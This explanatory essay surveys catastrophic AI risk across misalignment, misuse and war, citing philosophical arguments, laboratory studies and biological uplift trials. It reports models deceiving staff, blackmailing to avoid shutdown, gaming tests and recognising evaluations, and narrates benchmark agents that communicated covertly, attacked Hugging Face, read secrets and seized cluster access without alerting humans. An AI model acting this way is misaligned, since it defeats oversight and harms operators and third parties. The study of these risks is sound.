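# Catastrophic risk from advanced AI: comparing misalignment, misuse and great-power conflict

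## What are the three pathways, and what counts as a catastrophe?

Catastrophic risk from advanced AI is the possibility that AI systems, through their own behaviour or through what people and governments do with them, cause death or a permanent loss of freedom on a global scale. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised this worry in the middle of the last century. It reached mainstream politics in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Meta's leaders had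 not signed.

The sentence does not specify how AI could cause extinction. It also lists nuclear war as a separate danger of similar size, although AI might help cause one. People could therefore sign it with different disasters in mind. Most of those disasters follow one of three pathways, roughly distinguished by who intends the harm.

In misalignment, the AI system itself has the harmful aim, pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), describes a small example in which an AI confidently gives its human overseers an answer that it knows is wrong, and the answer passes their checks. The paper uses "knowing" very broadly, to include biases instilled by training, and the argument does not require the AI to be malicious or conscious. The feared large-scale result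 is loss of control, where humans can no longer correct, stop or overrule the systems.

In misuse, a person intends the harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800. The cult wanted to bring about the end of the world but was far from having the means. An AI that could guide such a group through making a contagious pathogen would provide some of those means. This added ability is usually called uplift. Misuse also covers people who use AI to seize power and keep it.

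In great-power conflict, typically nobody sets out to cause the catastrophe, though somebody eventually gives the order to fire. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes how this could happen between nuclear powers. Deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after a first strike. AI could undermine deterrence without controlling any weapon, if it let one state track its rival's submarines and missiles closely enough to destroy them. The rival would then have a reason to escalate early in any crisis, even if its motives were purely defensive.

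The test of intent works least well for this third pathway. A state might deliberately start a war, hoping to secure a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, which Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, would call "state weaponization". It still makes sense to count this as great-power conflict, because the fighting between states does the damage and diplomacy and deterrence are the main defences however the war began. Unintended harm also extends far beyond war. Critch and Russell point to the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Humans reversed the damage afterwards. They also describe a scenario in which automated companies trade more and more with each other until they no longer need human workers or customers, and then slowly use up the farmland and water that people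 live on. This catastrophe fits awkwardly into the three pathways because nobody intends it and it involves no war.

### Where the division comes from

In 2019, most writers on AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Their example was the European railway system of 1914. According to one prominent account of the First World War's origins, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped turn a set of mostly defensive moves into a general war. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a third perspective, structure, for situations in which the risk would stay about the same even if any one person behaved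 better.

They also used it to reinterpret accidents. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. So structure is partly a kind of risk and partly a cause of the other kinds, and later lists differ in how they classify it.

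Hendrycks and colleagues sorted risks by cause into four categories: malicious use (intentional), AI race (environmental), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the system). This splits the older accident category into organizational risks, such as leaks, thefts and Chernobyl-style mishaps, and rogue AIs, which have goals of their own. Shah and colleagues later made a similar distinction based on what the system knew. An AI that overloads a power line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance has made a mistake; one that knowingly acts against its developer's intent is misaligned. Their paper, which Allan Dafoe also co-authored, keeps structural risks as a category but excludes them from its scope because a developer can do little about them alone.

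*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists four core risks: loss of control, misuse, war, and authoritarianism or lock-in, meaning that harmful values or rulers become impossible to dislodge. War is listed separately because the paper compares government strategies, and war is too important to that comparison to be included in a broader category. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superhuman AI to cause extinction by default. They treat racing and the spread of dangerous capabilities as factors that make the four core risks worse.

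In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, starts instead by asking what should worry a national security adviser if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" suddenly appeared. He lists five concerns, which do not include war between existing powers.

| Source | Misalignment | Misuse | Great-power conflict | Other headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Part of "accidents" | "Misuse" | Part of "structure" | None, but "structure" also takes in monopoly, job loss and lost privacy |
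| Hendrycks and colleagues | "Rogue AIs" | "Malicious use" | Part of "AI race" | "Organizational risks" |
| Barnett and Scher | "Loss of control" | "Misuse", including accidental harm by incautious actors | "War" | "Authoritarianism/Lock-in" |
| Amodei | "Autonomy risks" | Split into "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" | No heading | "Economic disruption" and "indirect effects" |

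The misuse and misalignment categories are fairly stable, and they are worth keeping separate. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that an AI aligned with human goals still creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans.

Classifications of AI risk treat war inconsistently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) is the most official survey of the field, with an advisory panel that includes nominees from more than 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations, but it has no chapter on war. Its headings are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the systemic part covers labour markets and human autonomy. A reader who learned the subject from that report or from Amodei's headings could easily conclude that catastrophe could come only from misalignment or misuse.

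Lock-in differs from the other three entries in Barnett and Scher's list because it describes where the world ends up but not how it got there. A dictator with obedient AI could cause it, which is roughly Amodei's "misuse for seizing power", and so could the winner of a war. Amodei separates this kind of misuse from misuse by terrorists, which is useful because terrorists and would-be dictators need different capabilities. Restricting access to a few trusted people hinders terrorists but may create a would-be dictator.

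### Cases on the border

None of these schemes sorts every case. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database built from existing classifications, codes each risk by which entity acted, whether it acted intentionally, and when in the system's life the risk arose. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, report that many of the repository's more than 1,600 risks do not fit cleanly into a single category.

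An accident with a weapon is one such case. If a laboratory used AI to design a dangerous virus for vaccine research and the virus escaped, no person or system would have meant any harm, and no rivalry would have driven anyone to it. Barnett and Scher's definition of misuse would cover the escape, but a definition that requires intent would not. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* takes it to argue that negligent but unintended events, which fall somewhere between accident and misuse, might account for most of the probability of an existential disaster. Rohin Shah replied that calling something an accident need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

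A state might steal a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Hendrycks and colleagues classify theft as an organizational risk, a failure of the developer's security, while Barnett and Scher say it spreads capabilities and intensifies racing. The theft itself kills nobody, so the pathway depends on what happens next. The state might use the model to entrench its rulers, which is misuse, or rush to build a successor that it cannot control, which is misalignment. Its rival might also respond with force, which would be great-power conflict.

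The hardest case to classify is a misaligned system that causes a war. Suppose a military warning system pursues some goal of its own and feeds commanders a false picture of an incoming attack, and they respond by launching missiles. A forecaster who classifies catastrophes by their origin would count this as misalignment, while one who classifies them by the last step would count it as war. The two could publish different numbers even if they agreed on all the facts, and anyone who added the first forecaster's misalignment estimate to the second's war estimate would count the same event twice. Shah and colleagues accept such overlaps. In their example, a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help copy it out of the laboratory, and they recommend applying the safeguards against both misalignment and misuse. That is sensible engineering advice, but it doesn't settle how a forecaster should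 classify the event.

### Three sizes of disaster

In the broad sense, a catastrophe is harm on a global scale. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at about 10% of the world's population affected, with eventual recovery still possible. Forecasting studies often use a stricter threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, which today means more than 800 million people. The 1918 influenza pandemic would not meet it, because it killed 50 to 100 million people, less than a tenth of the world's population at the time.

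An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity never recovers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002. His original definition, quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page, covers the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Human extinction is the clearest example. Greaves (2023) describes others in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave survivors at subsistence level who never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world.

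Greaves adds two complications that matter for AI. First, human extinction need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if other intelligent and sentient beings replaced humans and flourished. Second, people living just after a global takeover could judge only that it was probably permanent. This is partly why Greaves leans towards defining existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value, which is the average value of possible futures weighted by their probability.

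The choice of yardstick can reorder the pathways. Some invented numbers show how:

- A great-power war has a 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, but only one such war in a hundred kills everyone.
- Misaligned AI has a 4% chance of taking over. Every takeover kills at least a tenth of humanity and is permanent, and half of them kill everyone.
- Misuse has a 5% chance of producing a permanent world dictatorship that kills comparatively few people.

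In this example, war is the largest risk if catastrophe means the death of a tenth of humanity, at 10% against 4% for misalignment. Misalignment is the largest if it means extinction, at 2%, while war drops to 0.1%. Misuse is the largest if it means existential catastrophe, at 5%, just ahead of misalignment, as long as civilisation usually recovers from wars that leave survivors. All three rankings follow from the same beliefs about how the world works, so when two people disagree about which AI risk is "biggest", it helps to check first whether they are measuring the same thing.

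### The systems in question

Different pathways depend on different properties of AI, so a few technical terms recur. A model is a program that has learned from data and stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers called weights. Frontier models are general-purpose models that are among the best of their time. An AI agent is a system that acts in the world with limited human oversight, for example by running software or ordering materials. Loss of control is mainly a worry about agents. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall such a model after release, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and nobody monitors what they do with it. Open weights are therefore central to arguments about misuse.

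Superintelligence is the most demanding term. Barnett and Scher define it as AI that can substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Amodei's term "powerful AI" is somewhat less demanding. It describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Much of the argument about war depends on whether the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive advantage over the rest.

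As of December 2026 no system meets the definition of superintelligence, but the gap has narrowed quickly. In January Amodei wrote that AI, which had struggled with primary-school arithmetic three years earlier, was beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and that some of the strongest engineers were handing over almost all their coding to it. The strongest public models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. The best open-weight models trail them by some months, which limits how long any dangerous ability is confined to a few developers. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues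 judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that systems at that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control. That evidence is now more than a year old, and methods for aligning and monitoring the newer models remain imperfect.

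## How could misaligned AI cause a catastrophe?

Philosophers worked out the case for loss of control well before anyone had systems to test it on. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the leading version, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, as six premises in order to attack it. Condensed to five, the argument runs:

1. People build AI systems that are capable enough to overpower humanity and that pursue goals over long periods.
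2. Some of these systems acquire goals that their developers did not intend.
3. Power helps with almost any goal.
4. Some of the misaligned systems therefore seek power over people.
5. People fail to stop them and lose control for good.

Here, saying that an AI system has a goal means only that it keeps steering the world towards a particular outcome, which is less than the word implies for humans. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in this sense because it finds a new plan whenever an opponent blocks its current one, even though it has no feelings about winning.

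### Capable systems with long-term goals

*The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most confident defence of the first premise. It argues that AI has no reason to stop at the human level. For example, AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch and could outplay every human within three days. *The Problem* also argues that long projects require goals. The world keeps disrupting plans, so a system can finish a months-long task only if it persistently works around obstacles, and a person who wants to retrain it or switch it off is also an obstacle.

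The premise fails if progress stalls, or if companies settle for AI that only advises people and doesn't act on its own. Neither seems likely at the end of 2026, when agents already handle day-long software tasks. A stronger objection is that AI has no physical body. Amodei considers this the best counterargument to the idea that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could take over the world, but he isn't persuaded. Such systems could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars or design new machines. They could also get people to do physical work for them, since people already do plenty of work for others they have never met.

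### How training produces unintended goals

Developers train a modern AI by repeatedly adjusting the model's weights towards whatever scores well on the training tasks. They do not write goals into it. If two different goals would lead to the same scores, the scores do not favour the one the developers intended.

A simple experiment that Thorstad describes shows how this goes wrong. Researchers trained an agent in a game where it opens chests with keys. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that each training level has ten chests and three keys, and that one possible agent values only opened chests while another also values keys for their own sake. On these levels they behave identically: each takes all three keys, opens three chests and earns the same reward. Now put both agents on a level with ten keys and three chests. The first agent takes three keys, opens every chest and stops. The second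 goes on to collect the other seven keys, which open nothing. Collecting keys was a good proxy for success only while keys were scarce, and the real agent turned out to value keys for their own sake. On levels full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, distinguishes it from specification gaming, where developers reward the wrong thing and the system learns exactly what they rewarded. OpenAI rewarded an agent in a boat-racing game for hitting targets along the course, and it circled through the same targets, crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. Hadshar also describes a healthcare screening system, in use in 2019, that predicted what patients would cost as a stand-in for how sick they were. Because the health system spent less on Black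 patients, the software rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

Thorstad accepts all this but objects to the leap from these examples to catastrophe. An AI that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned, but not worrying. The argument needs systems whose goals are so far off that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve them, and no known example comes close. Many of the examples also involve very simple systems, whereas a language model that has learned from a vast range of human writing can explain why hoarding keys misses the point. Thorstad told GPT-4o, by then an outdated OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it declined for sensible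 moral reasons.

MIRI argues that a model can pass an ethics test without having human values. Its researchers compare training to evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes and produced people who like sugar and fat. Those tastes tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. There is also some evidence that greater capability doesn't solve the problem. Hadshar cites an experiment in which researchers gave agents badly specified goals, and the more capable agents strayed further from what the researchers wanted, sometimes very suddenly. For the purposes of catastrophic risk, the premise would be false if understanding human values better reliably led systems to act on them.

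### Does more power always help?

In 2012 Nick Bostrom argued that some means are useful for so many ends that we can predict an agent will have reason to pursue them without knowing its final goal. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* quotes Bostrom's example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself. Of the convergent means, power worries people most.

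Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the idea mathematically in 2021. They treated power as the ability to reach valuable states later on and asked how many possible goals favour keeping options open. Suppose, as a simple example, that shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying switched on leaves *n* other outcomes within reach. If every ranking of the *n* + 1 outcomes is equally likely, the probability that the agent's favourite requires staying on is *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 75% when there are three other outcomes and 99% when there are ninety-nine. Thorstad replies that such theorems do not establish that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. An agent could favour staying switched on without seeking to control the world. The example also assumes that goals are chosen at random, which is not how training works.

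Sharadin's own objection is about how much power is useful. Whether an action promotes a goal depends on the alternative, and the fair alternative to seizing extreme power is acquiring a moderate amount. Sharadin argues that extreme power does not generally promote a goal better than moderate power does, especially after counting the drawbacks of trying to get it.

A little arithmetic shows what this dispute turns on. Let *M* be the value an agent expects if it sticks with moderate power, *T* the value after a successful takeover and *F* the value after a failed one. An agent that maximises expected value attempts a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds (*M* − *F*)/(*T* − *F*). Some invented numbers:

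- An AI wants to cure one disease. It has a 95% chance with a well-funded laboratory, 99% if it runs the world, and 0% if people catch it trying to take over and shut it down. It should try only if its odds of success are above 96%.
- An AI wants as many digits of pi as possible, and running the world would let it calculate a thousand times as many. If failure again means getting nothing, any chance above one in a thousand is enough.

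Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer both of Sharadin's points. They argue that developers have strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals, and that an AI with such a goal, like calculating ever more digits, can always use more resources. They also argue that an AI far more capable than humans could disempower them easily, so even the disease-curing AI might exceed its 96% threshold. They add that a system that can do many things at once can pursue its goal and gather power at the same time. Similarly, people look after their health in many ways, even though drinking water may matter most for staying alive.

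Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a compatible conclusion through formal analysis. The claim that power is a convergent goal contains some truth, but it may have little predictive value, because one can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Sharadin's objection therefore looks fairly strong for today's AI and much weaker for a superintelligence. This is a problem because nobody can safely experiment on a superintelligence.

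Besides seeking power, another supposed convergent goal is preserving one's current goals. MIRI expects a capable AI to resist retraining, because a retrained AI would stop working towards the old goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, resistance to retraining would have to come from something other than rationality alone, such as habits learned in training.

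### Would a system act on it?

Thorstad uses the example of bank robbery to distinguish what would help an agent from what the agent will do. Money helps with most people's goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it. They also care about other things, such as fairness and the welfare of others, and few would abandon these for a large gain. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe because power is useful therefore has to show that AI systems would lack such scruples almost entirely.

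A more radical objection is that AI will not have a goal to maximise at all. In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever behaviour earned it. The result may be a bundle of competing rules of thumb, each responding to particular situations, much like fast, automatic human decision-making. Such a system might grab resources in one context and ignore them in the next. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that such a network can still learn to plan, because planning is useful for so many tasks, and a planner would notice that power is useful too. Even without planning, training selects rules of thumb that work, and some of those may seek power. This reply seems right that a bundle of habits could be dangerous, but it leaves open how often that would happen.

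Amodei accepts that weaker conclusion, but denies that anyone can show from first principles that misalignment is inevitable or even probable. Amodei thinks arguments that claim to show this rely on a hidden assumption that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. In Anthropic's research, models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations or "personas" from the text they learn from, and later training seems mostly to select among these. Amodei worries about a version of the argument that doesn't require a single goal. In this version, training produces many kinds of strange behaviour. Some of it will be coherent and persistent, since developers want AI that can stay on long tasks, and some will be destructive. A model might copy the rebellious machines of science fiction, decide that humanity deserves extermination because of how it treats animals, or conclude that it is in a video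 game whose goal is to defeat all other players.

None of those cases depends on instrumental convergence, so the objections to that thesis don't apply to them. But the weaker version gives no reason to expect disaster by default. Someone who accepts only the weaker version can still support heavy spending on safety, but can't share MIRI's near-certainty of disaster.

### Losing control at once, or slowly

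The last premise requires that people don't notice the danger in time, or can't act on it. MIRI expects AI to get better at deceiving its testers as it becomes more capable. It also argues that developers would have to align a superintelligence on the first critical try, because a failure could leave nobody to try again. Amodei doubts that well-behaved AI systems could keep misaligned ones in check, because AI companies share training techniques and many systems may derive from a handful of base models, so they could all go wrong in the same way.

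People could prevent a catastrophe if monitoring catches dangerous behaviour while they can still switch the system off. Testing before release probably can't guarantee this. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some alignment tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered the inner workings of a test model so that it would treat the situation as real, its behaviour got worse.

People could also lose control without any revolt. In the scenario usually called gradual disempowerment, companies hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper and better, governments do so to keep up, and each handover makes sense on its own. Critch and Russell describe one example, in which automated companies end up needing neither human workers nor human customers. Proponents argue that institutions have looked after ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If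 AI fills those roles, institutions will no longer need people for them, and anyone who wants to reverse course may no longer understand the systems they would have to take back.

This route does without the premises about unintended goals and power-seeking, since every AI involved might be doing what its owner asked. It relies instead on competition that keeps punishing anyone who holds back. It would fail if voters, owners or governments kept the practical ability to refuse and were willing to pay for using it. The evidence for it is mostly reasoning about incentives, and it is hard to say what an early warning would look like, because the first stages look like ordinary automation. (Whether losing control, by either route, would also mean extinction is a separate question.)

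### What laboratory studies have found

In 2023 Hadshar found no public examples of misaligned power-seeking in AI systems and judged the evidence for existential risk "concerning but inconclusive". Experimenters have since found much more evidence. Amodei describes three experiments with Claude, Anthropic's model. When researchers gave it training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived and undermined Anthropic employees who gave it instructions. When researchers told it that it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the off switch, and frontier models from the other major developers often did the same. In the third experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, then began behaving destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person.

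Critics object that experiments like these amount to entrapment, because the researchers build a situation in which bad behaviour is the logical next step and then present it as surprising. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain such traps too, which developers would recognise only in hindsight, and that the cheating experiment used real production training environments. This is a good answer for the cheating result, but the blackmail result is harder to interpret because a model trained on many thrillers may just be continuing a familiar plot.

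Anthropic fixed the cheating problem by changing the instructions to invite cheating, on the grounds that it would help its researchers understand the environments. The wider bad behaviour then went away. An AI that single-mindedly sought power shouldn't care whether it had permission to cheat, so this result fits the picture of personas much better than the picture of one hidden goal.

### The Hugging Face break-in

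In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. This is better evidence about motive than the blackmail experiment because nobody had designed the situation to bring out misbehaviour. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

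OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated from one another and from the internet. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages.

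Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for each other, and about 1,200 communicated this way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that OpenAI's automated scorer would also check how they had got those answers, so they spent days needlessly looking for ways to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search, and about 700 agents joined. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems.

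To find out why agents joined, METR had AI classifiers read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Agents could have more than one motive, and 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or records of other attempts, 66 in shared infrastructure or login credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

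The incident is strong evidence that training can produce unintended goals. OpenAI wanted agents that solve security tasks and got agents that tried to satisfy a scorer. The same problem appeared in the keys and chests example, but these systems are far more capable. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it.

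Instrumental convergence also has small-scale support. Credentials and access to other people's computers are useful for nearly anything, and some agents set their own tasks aside to collect them for the group. METR found that agents often had no clear plan for how the break-in would help and pursued it in case it turned up something useful. The agents' behaviour fit the prediction of self-preservation less well. Some ruined their own chances, or ended their own runs, so that others could learn about the scorer. Perhaps the group's goal had replaced their individual goals, or perhaps this was a habit from training in teamwork, which OpenAI thinks was also the origin of the unauthorised communication.

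Thorstad's argument that moral understanding makes dramatic misalignment unlikely looks weaker after the July attack. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. A few withdrew, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part. One noted that the attack was out of scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

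None of the transcripts that the investigators describe shows an agent aiming to disempower humanity or pursuing any goal beyond the benchmark. Many agents were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, but to fool the scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to deceive people. This is limited reassurance, because the argument that AI might seek power does not require a grand motive. In Bostrom's example, an AI takes the world's resources just to calculate pi. The investigators did not study whether agents like these would go on to do much greater harm if it were useful to them, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also relied on the agents' written reasoning, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung caution that nobody knows how accurately such text reflects what a model is computing.

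The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI was running the agents with reduced safeguards on tasks that called for hacking. In later tests, OpenAI found that the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce more than a hundredfold the tendency to compromise infrastructure. But Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing before release.

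People regained control, but late. In late May, one team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not learn of its significance. OpenAI says its monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these evaluations. Agents went on to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters before the company began stopping the runs on 19 July.

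The aftermath partly resembles the gradual version. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

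## How could people misuse AI to kill or rule on a large scale?

Nobody told the agents that attacked Hugging Face to do it, but someone could have asked for such an attack, and a model that obeyed would have been doing what its user intended. Catastrophic misuse takes two forms. A small group might use AI to cause destruction it could never have managed alone, with a pathogen or a wave of cyberattacks. For terrorists, the main obstacle to this is a lack of skill. Or people who already hold some power, such as a president, a general or the head of an AI company, might use AI to seize the rest. Their main obstacle is finding enough people who will obey them.

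### Attempts, success and severity

For destruction by small groups, a simple model helps to keep the arguments apart:

*expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity*

The attempt rate is the number of serious attempts per year, the success rate is the fraction that work, and severity is the average harm from a successful attempt. The numbers below are invented. The cyberattacks are the kind that occasionally kill someone by shutting down a hospital's computers.

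| | Attempts per year | Success rate | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, no AI | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 million | 1,000 |
| Biological weapons, AI raises success fivefold | 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 million | 5,000 |
| Cyberattacks, no AI | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Cyberattacks, AI raises attempts tenfold | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 100 |

AI has the larger proportional effect on cyberattacks here, but it adds far more deaths through biology. The averages also don't show how soon people would notice each increase. Cyberattacks succeed a hundred times a year even without AI, so a tenfold rise would be obvious within weeks. A biological attack succeeds about once in 5,000 years without AI and once in 1,000 years with it, so several decades without a successful attack would be almost no evidence of whether AI had raised the risk. This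 is why so much of the debate about biology depends on trials.

The table reflects where people usually expect AI to matter. Few groups have ever wanted to start a pandemic, and those that might have, such as Aum Shinrikyo, were short of skill. The main worry about biological weapons is therefore that AI will raise the success rate, though severity could rise too if AI helped experts make a pathogen worse than natural ones. Cybercrime has plenty of willing attackers, but each attack takes up their time, so AI is expected mainly to increase the number of attempts. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient and to let them work at greater scale, but probably not to change their goals.

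The three factors also affect one another. If groups hear that AI makes success more likely, more of them will try. The newcomers will probably be less competent than those who would have tried anyway, so the average success rate could fall even as total harm rises.

In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI raised novices' success rate in laboratory work fivefold. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The risk would double if, for example, people like those novices accounted for a quarter of it to begin with. Their quarter would grow fivefold, while the rest, from state programmes, trained scientists and accidents, would stay the same (0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2).

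### What trials of biological uplift have found

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) measures uplift relative to a baseline, which is what an adversary could achieve with other public tools, such as an ordinary internet search. The paper also describes an early trial by RAND, a research organisation, in which 15 teams planned a biological attack. RAND randomly assigned some teams to use only the internet and others to use a language model as well, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

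Models have since become very good at answering questions about biology. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 in early 2025 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. The leading models also match or exceed experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks that combine biology and software.

Novices can also access much of this knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on biology tasks they could do at a computer. Accuracy was over 17% with AI and about 5% without. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be a ratio of odds, which would explain why it is larger than 17 divided by 5.) On difficult virology questions, the average score was 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without.

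None of this required anyone to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial that did. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Half had access to frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, and the other half had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Staff gave no technical help, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

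Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is no sign of uplift, but with nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

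Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks after the fact. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced novices' success or more than doubled it, but a fivefold increase from these models looks very unlikely. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and their completion rate was higher at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Even so, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

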